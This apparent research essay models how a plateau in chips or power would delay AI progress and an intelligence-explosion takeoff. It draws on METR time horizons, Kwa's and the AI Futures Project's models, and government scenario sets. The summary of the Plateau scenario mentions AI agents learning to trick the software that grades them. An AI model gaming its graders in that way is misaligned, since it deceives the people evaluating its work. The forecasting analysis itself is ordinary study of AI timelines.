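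By spring, METR's tasks were too short for the strongest models. METR has warned since May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It added longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

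A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year. If the multiplier were still 1, the leading companies' research compute would also have to be growing about tenfold a year. OpenAI expected to spend three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. If each dollar also bought 40% more compute, its total compute would grow a little over fourfold. That would explain a doubling time of about 6 months, so something else must have contributed.

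One candidate is reinforcement learning, which companies expanded rapidly from a small base after 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable part of compute spending. Kokotajlo made the same argument in December 2025. If so, companies have been moving compute to a more productive use, which they can do only once, and the old relationship should return.

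AI labour is the other possible cause of the extra speed, and METR's assessment of Anthropic supports it. If AI labour accounts for much of that speed, the compute-only assumption is already failing, and a plateau would cause a shorter delay than the rule predicts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic was buying compute very rapidly at the time, so this finding is weak evidence about whether research would keep accelerating on a fixed supply.

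Spending plans have risen too. OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030 in February, and the figure in a July presentation was $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The July figure includes infrastructure, so part of the increase may be a change of definition. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year.

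The new, larger plan still implies a slowdown, though a milder one, because the rule depends on growth rather than the total. OpenAI's spending would have to grow by about 65% a year from $50 billion in 2026 to reach a five-year total of $856 billion by 2030. If chips keep giving 40% more compute per dollar each year, its compute would grow 2.3-fold a year and the time horizon would double every 10 months. With a five-year total of $600 billion, spending would grow by 45% a year and the time horizon would double about every 12 months.

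Growth would probably also be uneven. At a steady 65% a year, OpenAI would spend about $366 billion on compute in 2030, more than the $350 billion of revenue it projects for that year. Fast growth followed by a sharper slowdown looks more affordable, and it would delay the later milestones most.

### Freezing compute in Kwa's model

For the first years of a complete plateau, a model that follows software progress year by year is more useful than a long-run rule. Kwa's eight-parameter model for METR does this with two equations. In the notation used here, they are:

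growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^a × K^c / S^β

f = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀ / (K × S))^v)

L is human labour, K is compute, and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so human labour counts double when AI can do half of all tasks. The exponents a and c set the returns to labour and compute. E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly f rises as AI improves.

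Kwa did not publish a run with frozen compute, but the equations make one easy to calculate. Suppose compute, labour and automation all stop changing, and software efficiency starts at 1 with a growth rate of g. The first equation becomes dS/dt = g × S^(1−β), and its solution is:

S(t) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

Kwa's starting rate is fivefold a year, so g is the natural logarithm of 5, or 1.61. Kwa's range for β is 0.3 to 1. The table shows the factor by which software efficiency grows.

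| | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.3 | 3.7 | 20 | 60 |
| β = 0.65 | 3.0 | 9 | 17 |
| β = 1 | 2.6 | 6 | 9 |
| Growth stays at fivefold a year | 5 | 125 | 3,125 |

Software efficiency grows at an almost normal rate in the first year, at least for low values of β, which could mislead anyone watching for the effects of a plateau. By the end of the third year, it is growing only 1.3-fold to 1.9-fold a year.

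The loss of hardware growth adds to this. In Kwa's model, compute normally grows 2.6-fold a year, so effective compute starts out growing 2.6 × 5 = 13-fold a year. During the freeze, only software improves, and three years raise effective compute as much as 8 to 14 months did before. With Whitfill and colleagues' value for γ, the time horizon would grow 2.2- to 3.9-fold in those three years, which is one or two doublings instead of the five expected at the old rates.

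Hiring and automation would offset part of the loss. If research staff kept doubling every year and automation responded at a mid-range speed, the three-year gains would rise from 6, 9 and 20 to about 7, 12 and 37. Most of that increase comes from the extra researchers. Automation adds little because Kwa gives labour only 12% to 35% of the returns to research, and because the freeze also slows automation. If hiring stopped too, the table's figures would be more accurate.

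If every parameter takes the most favourable value in Kwa's ranges, software efficiency grows roughly 150-fold in three years despite the freeze, slightly more than the 125-fold gain from steady fivefold annual growth. This requires slowly diminishing returns, a large role for labour, fast automation and a high starting level of automation. These conditions may well be correlated, which would make the combination more likely than if they were independent.

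The same equations show how much a lasting plateau would delay near-complete automation. If AI starts out able to do 37.5% of research tasks, the middle of Kwa's range for January 2026, and automation responds to effective compute at a mid-range rate, reaching 99% takes about 2 million times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, that takes a little under 6 years, close to Kwa's median date of 2032. If compute is frozen, it takes around 40 years, even if β is 0.3 and the workforce keeps growing as Kwa assumes. With the fastest response in Kwa's range, reaching 99% takes only 2,100 times as much effective compute, and the freeze lengthens the wait from 3 years to between 7 and 8.

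How quickly better AI leads to automation therefore matters a great deal in a plateau. Kwa regards this as one of the two main uncertainties behind any timeline, along with how to measure software progress.

The model conservatively assumes that AI never automates all of the research, but it also lets a company replace scarce compute with enough labour, which is generous. Kwa defends this second assumption by arguing that the ratio of labour to compute changes little in the simulations. In a freeze the ratio would change a great deal, and if labour and compute are complements, these figures overstate how much the extra researchers would help.

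Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless someone deliberately slows AI or progress "hits a wall". Kwa's example of a wall includes slower growth of compute and labour from around 2030, with no new architectures and no productive new use for the companies' resources. Slower compute growth is therefore only part of what Kwa thinks it would take to delay these researchers past 2036.

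### One year in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast puts the arrival of a superhuman coder five years later than the forecast behind *AI 2027* did. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounts for about one of those years. That effect is modest, but it reflects slower growth rather than a plateau, and it doesn't separate compute from labour.

The old model had no experiment compute and implicitly assumed that software improvements never get harder to find (a β of zero). With β at zero, the freeze formula gives the full 125-fold gain after three years. In that model, a plateau in chips would have stopped training runs from growing but would not have slowed software progress. Correcting these two omissions in the new model therefore made the forecast more sensitive to a plateau, as well as later.

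The timing of a plateau matters as much as its size. If a superhuman AI researcher is due in 2027, as the forecasters now expect, a fall in new investment today would come too late to delay it much. A sudden loss of chips or power could still delay it, and so could AI systems taking much longer than expected to progress from benchmark results to real research.

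## A plateau during takeoff

Once AI does AI research, improvements in AI speed up further improvements. A company can then add research capacity without hiring people, and perhaps without buying chips. The rule that Whitfill and colleagues derived for compute slowdowns doesn't cover this stage, because its equations exclude an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. A plateau's effect on a takeoff depends mostly on whether research would keep accelerating with no new hardware.

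### The condition for takeoff without new hardware

Progress accelerates on fixed hardware if each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. If b is the length of one doubling divided by the length of the previous one, this condition is b < 1. The AI Futures Project estimates b for a company that has fully automated its research and whose AIs improve only in research taste, with no extra compute or coding labour. It combines estimates of how much more the best human researchers get from an experiment than the median researcher does, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how fast software improvements get harder to find.

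A simplified version shows how these fit together. Suppose a 1% rise in software efficiency makes AI's research m% more productive. On fixed hardware, the law of motion for software becomes:

growth rate of S ∝ S^m / S^β

Research speed doubles each time S grows by a factor of 2^(1/m). Over that stretch, the growth rate of S changes by a factor of 2^((m − β)/m), and the next doubling takes correspondingly more or less time:

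b = 2^(β/m − 1)

The condition therefore holds when m is larger than β, which means that AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder.

In the December 2025 AI Futures Model, the condition for acceleration, m > β, held in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the last (b = 1.2), which corresponds to an m about four-fifths the size of β. For that case to accelerate, AI's taste would have to respond about a quarter more strongly to better software. In the takeoff model behind *AI 2027*, b was about 0.7, which requires an m twice as large as β.

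The table shows how much this matters if the first doubling takes three months. It leaves out any upper limit on how good AI can become at research.

| b | Time until research is 32 times as fast | Time until research is 1,024 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 months | 10 months |
| 1 | 15 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 22 months | 6.5 years |

In the 38% of simulations that meet the condition, a hardware plateau would slow the takeoff without ending the acceleration. In the other 62%, progress on fixed hardware gradually slows. Some of the project's simulated takeoffs stall this way, and the company then needs more compute to reach superintelligence.

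Growing hardware can make up for a b above 1. If b is 1.2, the doublings keep a constant length as long as another source adds an extra 20% to research effort during each one. With three-month doublings, that source would have to multiply research effort by 2.1 a year. The project's forecasters estimate that ten times the experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort, so compute would have to grow about 6.3-fold a year. With six-month doublings, 2.5-fold growth would be enough, which is close to the 2.6-fold growth of the world's AI compute in late 2026. In the median case, then, whether a slower takeoff keeps its pace could depend on ordinary growth in chips and power.

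The project's own results are consistent with this. Only 17% of the simulations have doublings that shrink as quickly as in the *AI 2027* model, yet 38% get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence as fast as that model's median. (This 38% matches the figure above by coincidence.) Unlike the older model, the newer one includes growth in compute, and it also includes some contribution from coding automation. A plateau would remove the growth in compute.

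The 38% figure is also a year old, and what has happened since mostly supports a higher one. In August, Lifland raised two of the three estimates that go into b after seeing early results from a new test of AI's research taste. P-Zero Research, which developed the test, has found that Claude Opus 5 does about as well as human experts on its tasks. The speed-up that METR reported at Anthropic is weaker evidence because the company's compute was growing quickly at the time, but early automation and strong acceleration do tend to occur in the same simulations. A simple model by Tom Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues used in their November update, gives superintelligence in about a year, assuming software alone can drive the explosion.

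### Freezing hardware early or late

The AI Futures Model can also simulate a halt in compute growth. With Kokotajlo's parameters and normal growth in compute, one version of the model forecasts the Automated Coder (AC) in early 2030 and superintelligence 1.33 years later. If compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2029, AC is delayed by only a year, but the takeoff that follows lasts 4 years. If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, AC arrives in 2039 and the takeoff lasts well over 5 years.

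A plateau that barely delays the start of a takeoff can therefore triple the takeoff's length. The company starts the takeoff with less compute than it would otherwise have had, and it receives no additional compute during the takeoff.

Gan's model of an American and a Chinese AI programme is simple enough to work out the effect of timing by hand. Capability runs from 0 at AC to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), and it advances according to:

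growth of capability = θ × 10^capability × √(research compute)

Research at TED-AI is therefore ten times as fast as at AC for the same compute. The constant θ makes the whole takeoff last 18 months when compute doubles every six months. The 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the model illustrates how a takeoff might respond to a plateau but does not forecast how long one will last.

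Solving the equation with different compute paths gives these results:

| Compute | AC to TED-AI |
|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 18 months |
| Stops growing at AC | 32 months |
| Stops growing when capability reaches 0.5 | 18 months and a week |

In the third case, three months of missing chip deliveries can't make much difference because research is already so fast. At full speed, the first half of the capability scale takes 15 months and the second half only 3. Gan's model has no separate step for training new models, and including one would make a late freeze matter somewhat more.

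A physical plateau differs from a deliberate pause in research during which chips keep arriving. If a company in Gan's model stopped its capability research for a year at AC, it would restart with four times the compute and finish the takeoff in 11 months instead of 18, so the pause would delay TED-AI by only about 5 months. A power shortage could have the same effect if companies kept buying chips they couldn't yet switch on, because progress would jump once the electricity came. A chip shortage would not build up this reserve of unused chips.

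Companies could also respond to a plateau by moving compute from customers to research. Gan's company uses half its compute for capability research, so it could at most double that amount, which would make research 1.4 times as fast. It could do this only once, and it would lose the revenue that pays for the hardware.

### New software has to wait for training

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model calculated a company's effective compute by multiplying all the training compute the company had ever used by its latest software efficiency. A new method therefore improved the company's best AI on the day researchers found it, whereas in practice the company has to train an AI with the method first. The August version by Lifland and colleagues simulates the leading AI's training run, which makes the forecast takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

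The new version treats training as one continuous run. If T is the amount of training compute the company uses per year, effective compute E grows by:

growth of E per year = T × S

Software efficiency S now raises the value of the company's future compute, but not of compute it has already used.

Suppose effective compute has been growing at a rate of 13-fold a year, the starting pace in Kwa's model for METR, and automated researchers then improve software tenfold overnight. Under the old method, effective compute would also rise tenfold overnight. Under the new one, the same rise would take about 4 months of training, or 3.5 years if the company had lost nine-tenths of its training compute. Training time is therefore a modest obstacle if a company's hardware has merely stopped growing, but a severe one if the company has lost most of it.

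Delays of fixed length matter much less than a plateau. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model in their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait to which Anthropic has committed delays it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Physical problems that delay each new model by a few weeks, such as slow delivery of servers, should have a similarly small effect.

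### Cutting research compute tenfold

The August change also let the forecasters simulate a sudden loss of compute. In the case they have studied most closely, a company loses nine-tenths of its research compute, and the rest then stays constant. Research compute here covers everything the company uses for experiments, running automated researchers and final training runs, and all three shrink by the same proportion.

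Suppose a company has put 100 units of compute into training and planned to use another 100 this year, but a cut reduces the new compute to 10. At the start of the year, its researchers double software efficiency. Its effective compute at the end of the year should be 100 + 10 × 2 = 120 units, compared with 100 + 100 × 2 = 300 without the cut.

Cutting both the stock of training compute and the yearly addition tenfold gives (10 + 10) × 2 = 40 units. This overstates the damage, because the company ends the year with less than the 100 units it started with, as if it had deleted its best model. Cutting only the yearly addition and multiplying the whole total by the new software efficiency gives (100 + 10) × 2 = 220 units, which understates the damage because most of the gain comes from applying the new methods to training that the company finished before they existed.

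The correct treatment gives a formula for the slowdown, which can be derived in five steps. Suppose compute falls by a factor of k, and research effort falls by a factor of r as a result. (Here r no longer means the returns to research.) Let N be how many times slower progress is than at a company whose compute stopped growing at the same moment but was not cut.

1. Effective compute grows at the relative rate g = T × S / E. When T drops by a factor of k, so does g, and progress at first slows by the full factor of k.
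2. Software keeps improving while E hardly moves, so g recovers. With T constant, it moves towards the growth rate of software and settles there.
3. Now compare the two companies when each has reached the same effective compute. Once g equals the growth rate of software, S = g × E / T. The company with the cut has a g that is N times smaller and a T that is k times smaller, so its software is k/N times as efficient as the other company's. It has had to make up for missing hardware with better software.
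4. Better software is harder to improve. By the law of motion, its growth rate is lower by a factor of r for the lost research effort and by another factor of (k/N)^β for the added difficulty. This gives N = r × (k/N)^β.
5. Solving for N gives:

N = (r × k^β)^(1/(1+β))

N is a weighted geometric average of r and k, with k weighted β times as heavily as r. If β is close to zero, software barely gets harder to improve, so N is close to r and only the lost research effort matters. If β is very large, N approaches k, because the company can do almost nothing to replace the hardware.

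If a tenfold cut reduces research effort fourfold and β is 0.8, then N = (4 × 10^0.8)^(1/1.8), or about 6. The next table shows how N varies with the two uncertain inputs.

| Fall in research effort (r) | β = 0.3 | β = 0.8 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 3.4 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| 4 times | 4.9 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| 6 times | 6.8 | 7.5 | 8.4 |

Simulations with the full AI Futures Model agree well with the formula. Across the forecasters' parameter ranges, the tenfold cut slows progress by a median factor of about 6, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. With the parameters at their medians, the slowdown varies only between 5.2 and about 6, depending on how capable AI is at the time of the cut. If the cut comes two years before AC, when people still do much of the research, the median slowdown is about 5.

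Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. Faster progress from the same inputs implies a lower β, and so a smaller slowdown. The next most important parameter is how strongly research effort depends on experiment compute, which the forecasters estimated by polling AI researchers. Models of software progress also differ over the relative importance of labour and compute, and the poll doesn't settle the question. The forecasters also treated training as one continuous run. Some improvements require a company to start training from scratch, which takes far longer on a tenth of the hardware, so the true slowdown is probably somewhat larger.

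The factor of 6 compares two companies whose hardware has stopped growing, and a takeoff on growing hardware would be faster than either. If a takeoff would take one year with growing compute and two years with frozen compute, the tenfold cut would stretch the two years to about twelve. Mistakenly applying the factor to the one-year takeoff would give six years, about half as long.

Few physical shocks would remove nine-tenths of a company's running compute. A blockade of Taiwan or a shortage of new power would leave existing data centres working. Smaller losses are more likely. If research effort responds to them as in the example (a compute exponent of 0.6), the formula gives progress about 1.4 times slower after a loss of a third of research compute, and 1.7 times slower after a loss of half.

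Companies or governments could also make a large cut in research compute on purpose. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example of a company today, the share is 64%, so the cap would cut research compute a little over fourfold. The formula gives a threefold slowdown if compute is frozen, but under the cap the company's total compute would keep growing. At 2.6-fold a year, its research compute would return to its old level in about 18 months. The same cut during a hardware plateau would last as long as the plateau.

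The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that most of the time gained from such a cut comes early in the takeoff. Gan's full-speed takeoff spends 15 of its 18 months in the first half of the capability scale. If a cut made every stage six times longer, the first half would gain 75 months and the second half 15. A rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research would add most of its time late in the takeoff, because a nine-month-old model is furthest behind when progress is fastest. A loss of hardware resembles the cut, so it would add more time with moderately capable AI than with AI close to superintelligence.

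### AI that speeds up hardware

So far we have assumed that hardware stops growing and stays flat whatever AI can do. But AI that can do AI research could probably also help design chips, run factories and plan power stations. A fast takeoff might then end the plateau, so the two assumptions depend on each other.

The main AI Futures Model leaves this out, but the older Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson built for Open Philanthropy, includes it. It calculates effective compute by multiplying software efficiency, computation per dollar and developer spending, and AI automation speeds up the growth of all three. Takeoff means the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about 12 years if humans do all the work and about 5 if AI helps. Davidson's summary doesn't give the share of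 this 7-year difference that comes from hardware. The model leaves out delays in training and deploying AI, which makes its takeoffs look faster than they would be.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters instead adjust their results by hand. In December 2025, Lifland's simulations gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow AC within three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, mainly to allow for AI that automates hardware research, hardware production and the wider economy. The chance of a takeoff in under a year rose only from 26% to 30%, although Lifland thinks such automation might make a substantial difference within a year. Much of Lifland's probability for takeoffs of one to three years therefore depends on hardware growing faster than usual, so a forecaster who expects a plateau should not use that adjustment.

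Halstead made a more mechanical adjustment in August. Each simulation receives a maximum takeoff length, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years or no limit. If going from AC to TED-AI takes longer, Halstead shortens it to the maximum. An eight-year takeoff thus has a 25% chance of becoming two years, a 25% chance of becoming five and a 50% chance of staying the same. Halstead also gives each simulation a 25% chance of a minimum length of six months, to allow for steps in AI research that the model omits.

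These limits apply to the same takeoffs that a hardware plateau would lengthen. Whether the limits are reasonable depends on how quickly AI could add to the supply of compute, which we can estimate roughly from the lead times for factories and power.

Better chip designs are the fastest route to more compute. Even an instant improvement in design would take about seven months to reach data centres, because the chips have to be made and installed. If power stayed flat, compute would grow only as fast as chips became more energy-efficient, at 26% to 40% a year. Doubling the pace of improvement would raise that to between 59% and 96%, provided that factories could replace the whole stock of chips quickly enough. Even 96% growth, a 1.96-fold increase, is less than the 2.5-fold a year needed to keep a median takeoff with six-month doublings from slowing down.

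New physical capacity takes years to build. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that even upgrading an existing chip factory takes about two years. New factories and grid connections take longer. If companies started work on the day AC arrived, almost none of the new factories would produce chips within two years.

A two-year maximum is therefore hard to justify from hardware unless AI shortens the lead times. Some lead times do contain slack, as xAI showed with Colossus, and AI could probably speed up engineering drawings, permit applications and fault-finding on production lines. It can't make concrete set faster or persuade a county to accept a power line. Robots could eventually do more of the construction, but someone has to build them first. On the common claim that the physical world becomes unrecognisable a few years after AI automates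 AI research, *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Denain and Ho, 2026) argues that people should look harder at what building things on that scale would involve.

The five-year maximum is easier to defend. It leaves time for a round of factory upgrades, for on-site power stations and for some new factories. Ten years leaves time for several rounds. Hardware considerations alone would favor moving weight from the two-year maximum to the longer ones, although Halstead's limits may also represent other kinds of automation.

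How long the plateau lasts also depends on its cause. If memory makers can't raise their output because too many chips fail inspection, capable AI might solve the problem within months. If a blockade has closed the sea routes around Taiwan, or lenders have stopped financing data centres, better engineering will do little until the blockade or credit squeeze ends.

AI would also tend to give less help with chips and power in the simulations where takeoff depends on more hardware. In simulations that meet the condition for takeoff on fixed hardware, very capable AI arrives early and could start work on chips and power at once, but the takeoff may be over before any new factory opens. In the other simulations, more hardware could still make takeoff possible, but AI improves more slowly and so can do less to help the factories. Halstead draws the maximum length independently of how fast AI is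 improving, so a simulation in which AI progress has almost stalled is as likely to receive the two-year limit as one in which progress is rapid.

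## How scenario writers deal with a plateau

Few published scenarios include a run in which the supply of chips or power stops growing. Some writers end the story before the limit arrives. Others build slower growth into the inputs, make the forecast conditional on no slowdown, give the plateau its own scenario, or recommend a plateau as a policy.

### The limit comes after the story ends

Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027 includes a slowdown that the story never reaches. Dean expected production of AI chips, measured by area, to grow by a factor of 1.65 a year until the end of 2027 and by only about 1.25 a year after that, because of a shortage of wafers. AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023. Dean calculated that they would need no more than about 40% by 2027, even if their output doubled every year. After that, there would be much less capacity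 left to take from other customers.

OpenBrain has superintelligence by about the end of 2027, so the wafer limit, which takes effect in 2028, comes too late to change the plot. This is a fair defence as long as the dates hold.

The slowdown is mild for the world as a whole. If performance per unit of area kept rising by 35% a year, output of new compute would grow 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. The world's stock of compute would reach about 370 million H100e at the end of 2029, compared with 530 million without the wafer limit.

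A plateau is more serious for the leading company, whose compute grows 3.4-fold a year in the forecast partly because its share of the world total keeps rising. Suppose that at the end of 2027 superintelligence still needs two or three more years of progress at the old pace, and that progress slows in proportion to the slowdown in the leader's compute growth, following the rule Whitfill and colleagues derived.

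| Progress still needed, in years at the old pace | Time needed if the leader's share keeps rising 1.5-fold a year | Time needed if the share stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 years | 4 years |
| 3 | 3.6 years | 6.3 years |

The middle column soon becomes unrealistic. A company that started with 20% of the world's AI compute would need about half of it in the two-year case and more than four-fifths in the three-year case. If the company's share stays constant, a delay of two or three years roughly doubles. The true delay would be somewhat shorter, because software progress takes time to slow down and the rule leaves out AI's own contribution to research.

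The forecasters' dates did slip by about this much. In December 2025 they expected the whole takeoff to come after Dean's slowdown began. Their November 2026 forecasts partly restore the defence, but they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at only 35% to 65%. The takeoff could still easily run into the years of slower growth.

Dean published the figures year by year, so anyone can do this calculation. Nothing in the story itself suggests that it depends so heavily on finishing on time.

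### Slower growth in the inputs

The AI Futures Model has no such gap, because it projects that growth in compute and research staff will slow within the period it covers. Such projections can be revised substantially. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected the world to have 435 GW of AI compute by 2030. *Europe 2031*, which draws on newer work by the same group, forecasts only about 370 GW for 2031.

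A slowdown built into the inputs affects every date the model produces, and a critic who disagrees with the projection can change it and run the model again. The weakness of this approach is that a single projection has to represent several quite different futures.

Suppose a milestone is three years away if compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, and nearly 11 years away if growth drops to 1.3-fold. The first outcome has an 80% chance and the second 20%. A modeller who averages the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale gets about 2.3-fold a year, which puts the milestone 3.5 years away. This forecast matches neither outcome, and it replaces a 20% chance of a delay of nearly eight years with a six-month delay that is treated as certain.

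A model that "includes a compute slowdown" may cover only the slowdown that the modeller expects, although a reader may think it also covers the risk of a plateau. To represent that risk, the model would have to draw a different compute path in each simulation, and some of those paths would have to go flat.

### A condition that excludes the slowdown

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have been conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the group's supplementary materials implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of the forecasters were leaving those slowdowns out. The group now thinks a conditional date is more informative than one that includes guesses about how much governments will slow AI down.

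It is less clear whether the condition excludes physical shortages. The forecasters' only example is government intervention, and the November update rules out only a substantial deliberate slowdown. The model's compute projection also allows for physical limits. If the condition does not exclude physical shortages, the forecast dates should already reflect the probability of a shortage of memory chips or gas turbines. But every simulation uses the same compute path, so the dates reflect the risk of an unexpected shortage only if a forecaster adjusts for it by hand.

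Other causes are hard to classify as either technical limits or deliberate attempts to slow AI. A county that refuses permission for a data centre is making a deliberate choice, not facing a technical limit. Local opposition has played a part in most of this year's cancelled or delayed American projects, so much of the present power problem is hard to classify. A blockade of Taiwan would also be deliberate, though its purpose might have nothing to do with AI. A loss of confidence among lenders is neither a technical limit nor an attempt to slow AI.

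Excluding shortages from a forecast can change it noticeably. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by some date without a shortage and a 10% chance with one, and the chance of a shortage is 25%. The overall probability is then 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40%, which is what a forecaster who includes shortages should publish. A forecaster who excludes them should publish 50%, and a reader who mistakes that for the overall probability will be too confident.

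Stating a condition like this is still better than saying nothing, because readers learn that something has been left out. The condition would be more useful with a list of the causes it excludes and a rough probability that it will hold.

### The plateau as a scenario of its own

Governments and research institutes usually publish scenarios in sets, and most sets include one in which AI progress slows. The cause of the slowdown is rarely just a shortage of energy or chips.

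The Plateau, one of Özcan and colleagues' scenarios, begins with a "data wall", where companies have used up the good text on the internet. Agents also learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. Investors lose interest in larger data centres as a trade war and a weak economy add to their doubts. In 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, tries one last training run with five times as much compute as any public model. In one ending the run disappoints and AI stocks crash. In the other it succeeds, rivals copy the method, and hackers misuse an openly available model.

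In The Plateau, compute growth slows because AI has disappointed, and AI becomes cheap and runs on phones and laptops. In a physical plateau, by contrast, customers still want more AI than suppliers can provide, so compute becomes scarce and expensive. A government that had prepared for cheap, widely available AI would be poorly prepared for a world in which a few companies had bought most of the scarce chips.

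The method behind the set helps explain the choice. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank where Özcan and colleagues work, began with 25 parameters and kept nine, partly because they were as causally independent as possible. Treating each of the nine as true or false gives 512 combinations, which the team filtered and grouped into a few stories. Among other parameters, it dropped chip supply and a disruption in Taiwan because it judged that they act "upstream" of the rest. None of the parameters it lists concerns electricity.

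Choosing independent parameters makes the scenarios more varied, but leaves out the shared causes that make assumptions fail together. A reader can see whether AI research has been automated in a given scenario, but not what would happen to all nine parameters if chip production stopped growing.

The team estimated training compute for each scenario. The largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in The Plateau and 3.5-fold in the takeoff scenario, and these growth rates fall each year to 0.7 and 0.9 times their previous values, respectively. If those multipliers apply to the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, the largest run grows about 13-fold over five years in The Plateau and about 170-fold in the takeoff scenario. Under the general assumptions, training therefore keeps growing even in The Plateau, the scenario with the least growth, although it stops growing in some of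 the individual endings.

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) comes closer to describing a physical plateau, with two scenarios in which progress slows after 2028. In Slow Burn, the causes are compute constraints, the limits of current AI designs and a lack of specialised data. In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and makes compute scarce. Businesses turn to cheaper open models that need less compute, the leading developers lose value, and a wider market correction follows. Few other published scenarios explain step by step how a chip shortage leads to financial losses.

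The two scenarios nevertheless describe AI in 2030 in almost the same words. In both, AI writes nearly all code and speeds up AI research without fully automating it. The writers scored both scenarios 1 for capability on a scale of 1 to 5. They had also included compute constraints in that score, which makes it difficult to express a future with scarce compute and very capable AI. That is the future to expect if software keeps improving during a plateau. The Government Office for Science does warn that compute and energy could be significant constraints in many futures, including those where its stories give them little attention.

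*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a report for the OECD (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), describes four rates of progress. In the slowest, Progress Stalls, AI hardly improves after 2025. Possible causes include limits on compute, weaker returns from larger models, a collapse in investment, public caution and government policy. Hobbs and colleagues compare this stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off near 500 knots because drag made faster flight impractical.

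The physical evidence in the same report suggests that power will first limit the growth of training runs around 2030, the last year the scenarios cover. A power shortage could therefore hardly explain a stall in 2025, and AI's progress in 2026 has in any case ruled that scenario out. With so many alternative causes, a reader also can't tell what would end the stall, or whether new power stations would help.

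The International Energy Agency starts from electricity instead of AI. According to its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, electricity use will roughly double across all data centres, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, and triple in AI-focused ones. Tripling in five years means growth of about 25% a year, half the 50% recorded in 2025. The agency thinks bottlenecks have made faster growth less likely in the near term, but sees it as possible after 2030. Its pessimistic case, Headwinds, combines weak AI revenue, local constraints and late electricity supplies.

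Even the energy agency's central projection would leave a rapid takeoff severely short of power. Its 950 terawatt-hours a year is an average draw of 108 GW. If data centres typically drew half their full capacity, the total capacity of all data centres would be 217 GW. *Europe 2031* projects about 370 GW for AI alone a year later. That gap is larger than any plausible error in converting between the units, so anyone who takes power figures from the energy agency and takeoff dates from the AI Futures Project is combining incompatible forecasts.

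The European, British and OECD scenarios come with no estimate of how likely each one is. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving estimates but decided to concentrate on the decisions that lead to each future. Scenarios without estimates suit a workshop for officials, who need to test a policy against several possibilities. They are much less useful to a forecaster, who learns that a plateau is conceivable but not how much weight to give it.

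### The plateau as a policy

Governments could also create a plateau on purpose. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. When the scenario came out in July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the project's view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it enough for the world to prepare.

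Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down the existing ones, of which they expect to find 98.5%. They move the chips to licensed data centres that each side can inspect. They then set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at about the level of the best human experts and use those AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

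In *AI 2040*, capability stops advancing while chips continue to accumulate. The plan includes a payment to every citizen that rises with compute production, from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, a 64-fold increase in two years. In a physical plateau such as a chip shortage, capability instead keeps rising slowly after chip growth stops.

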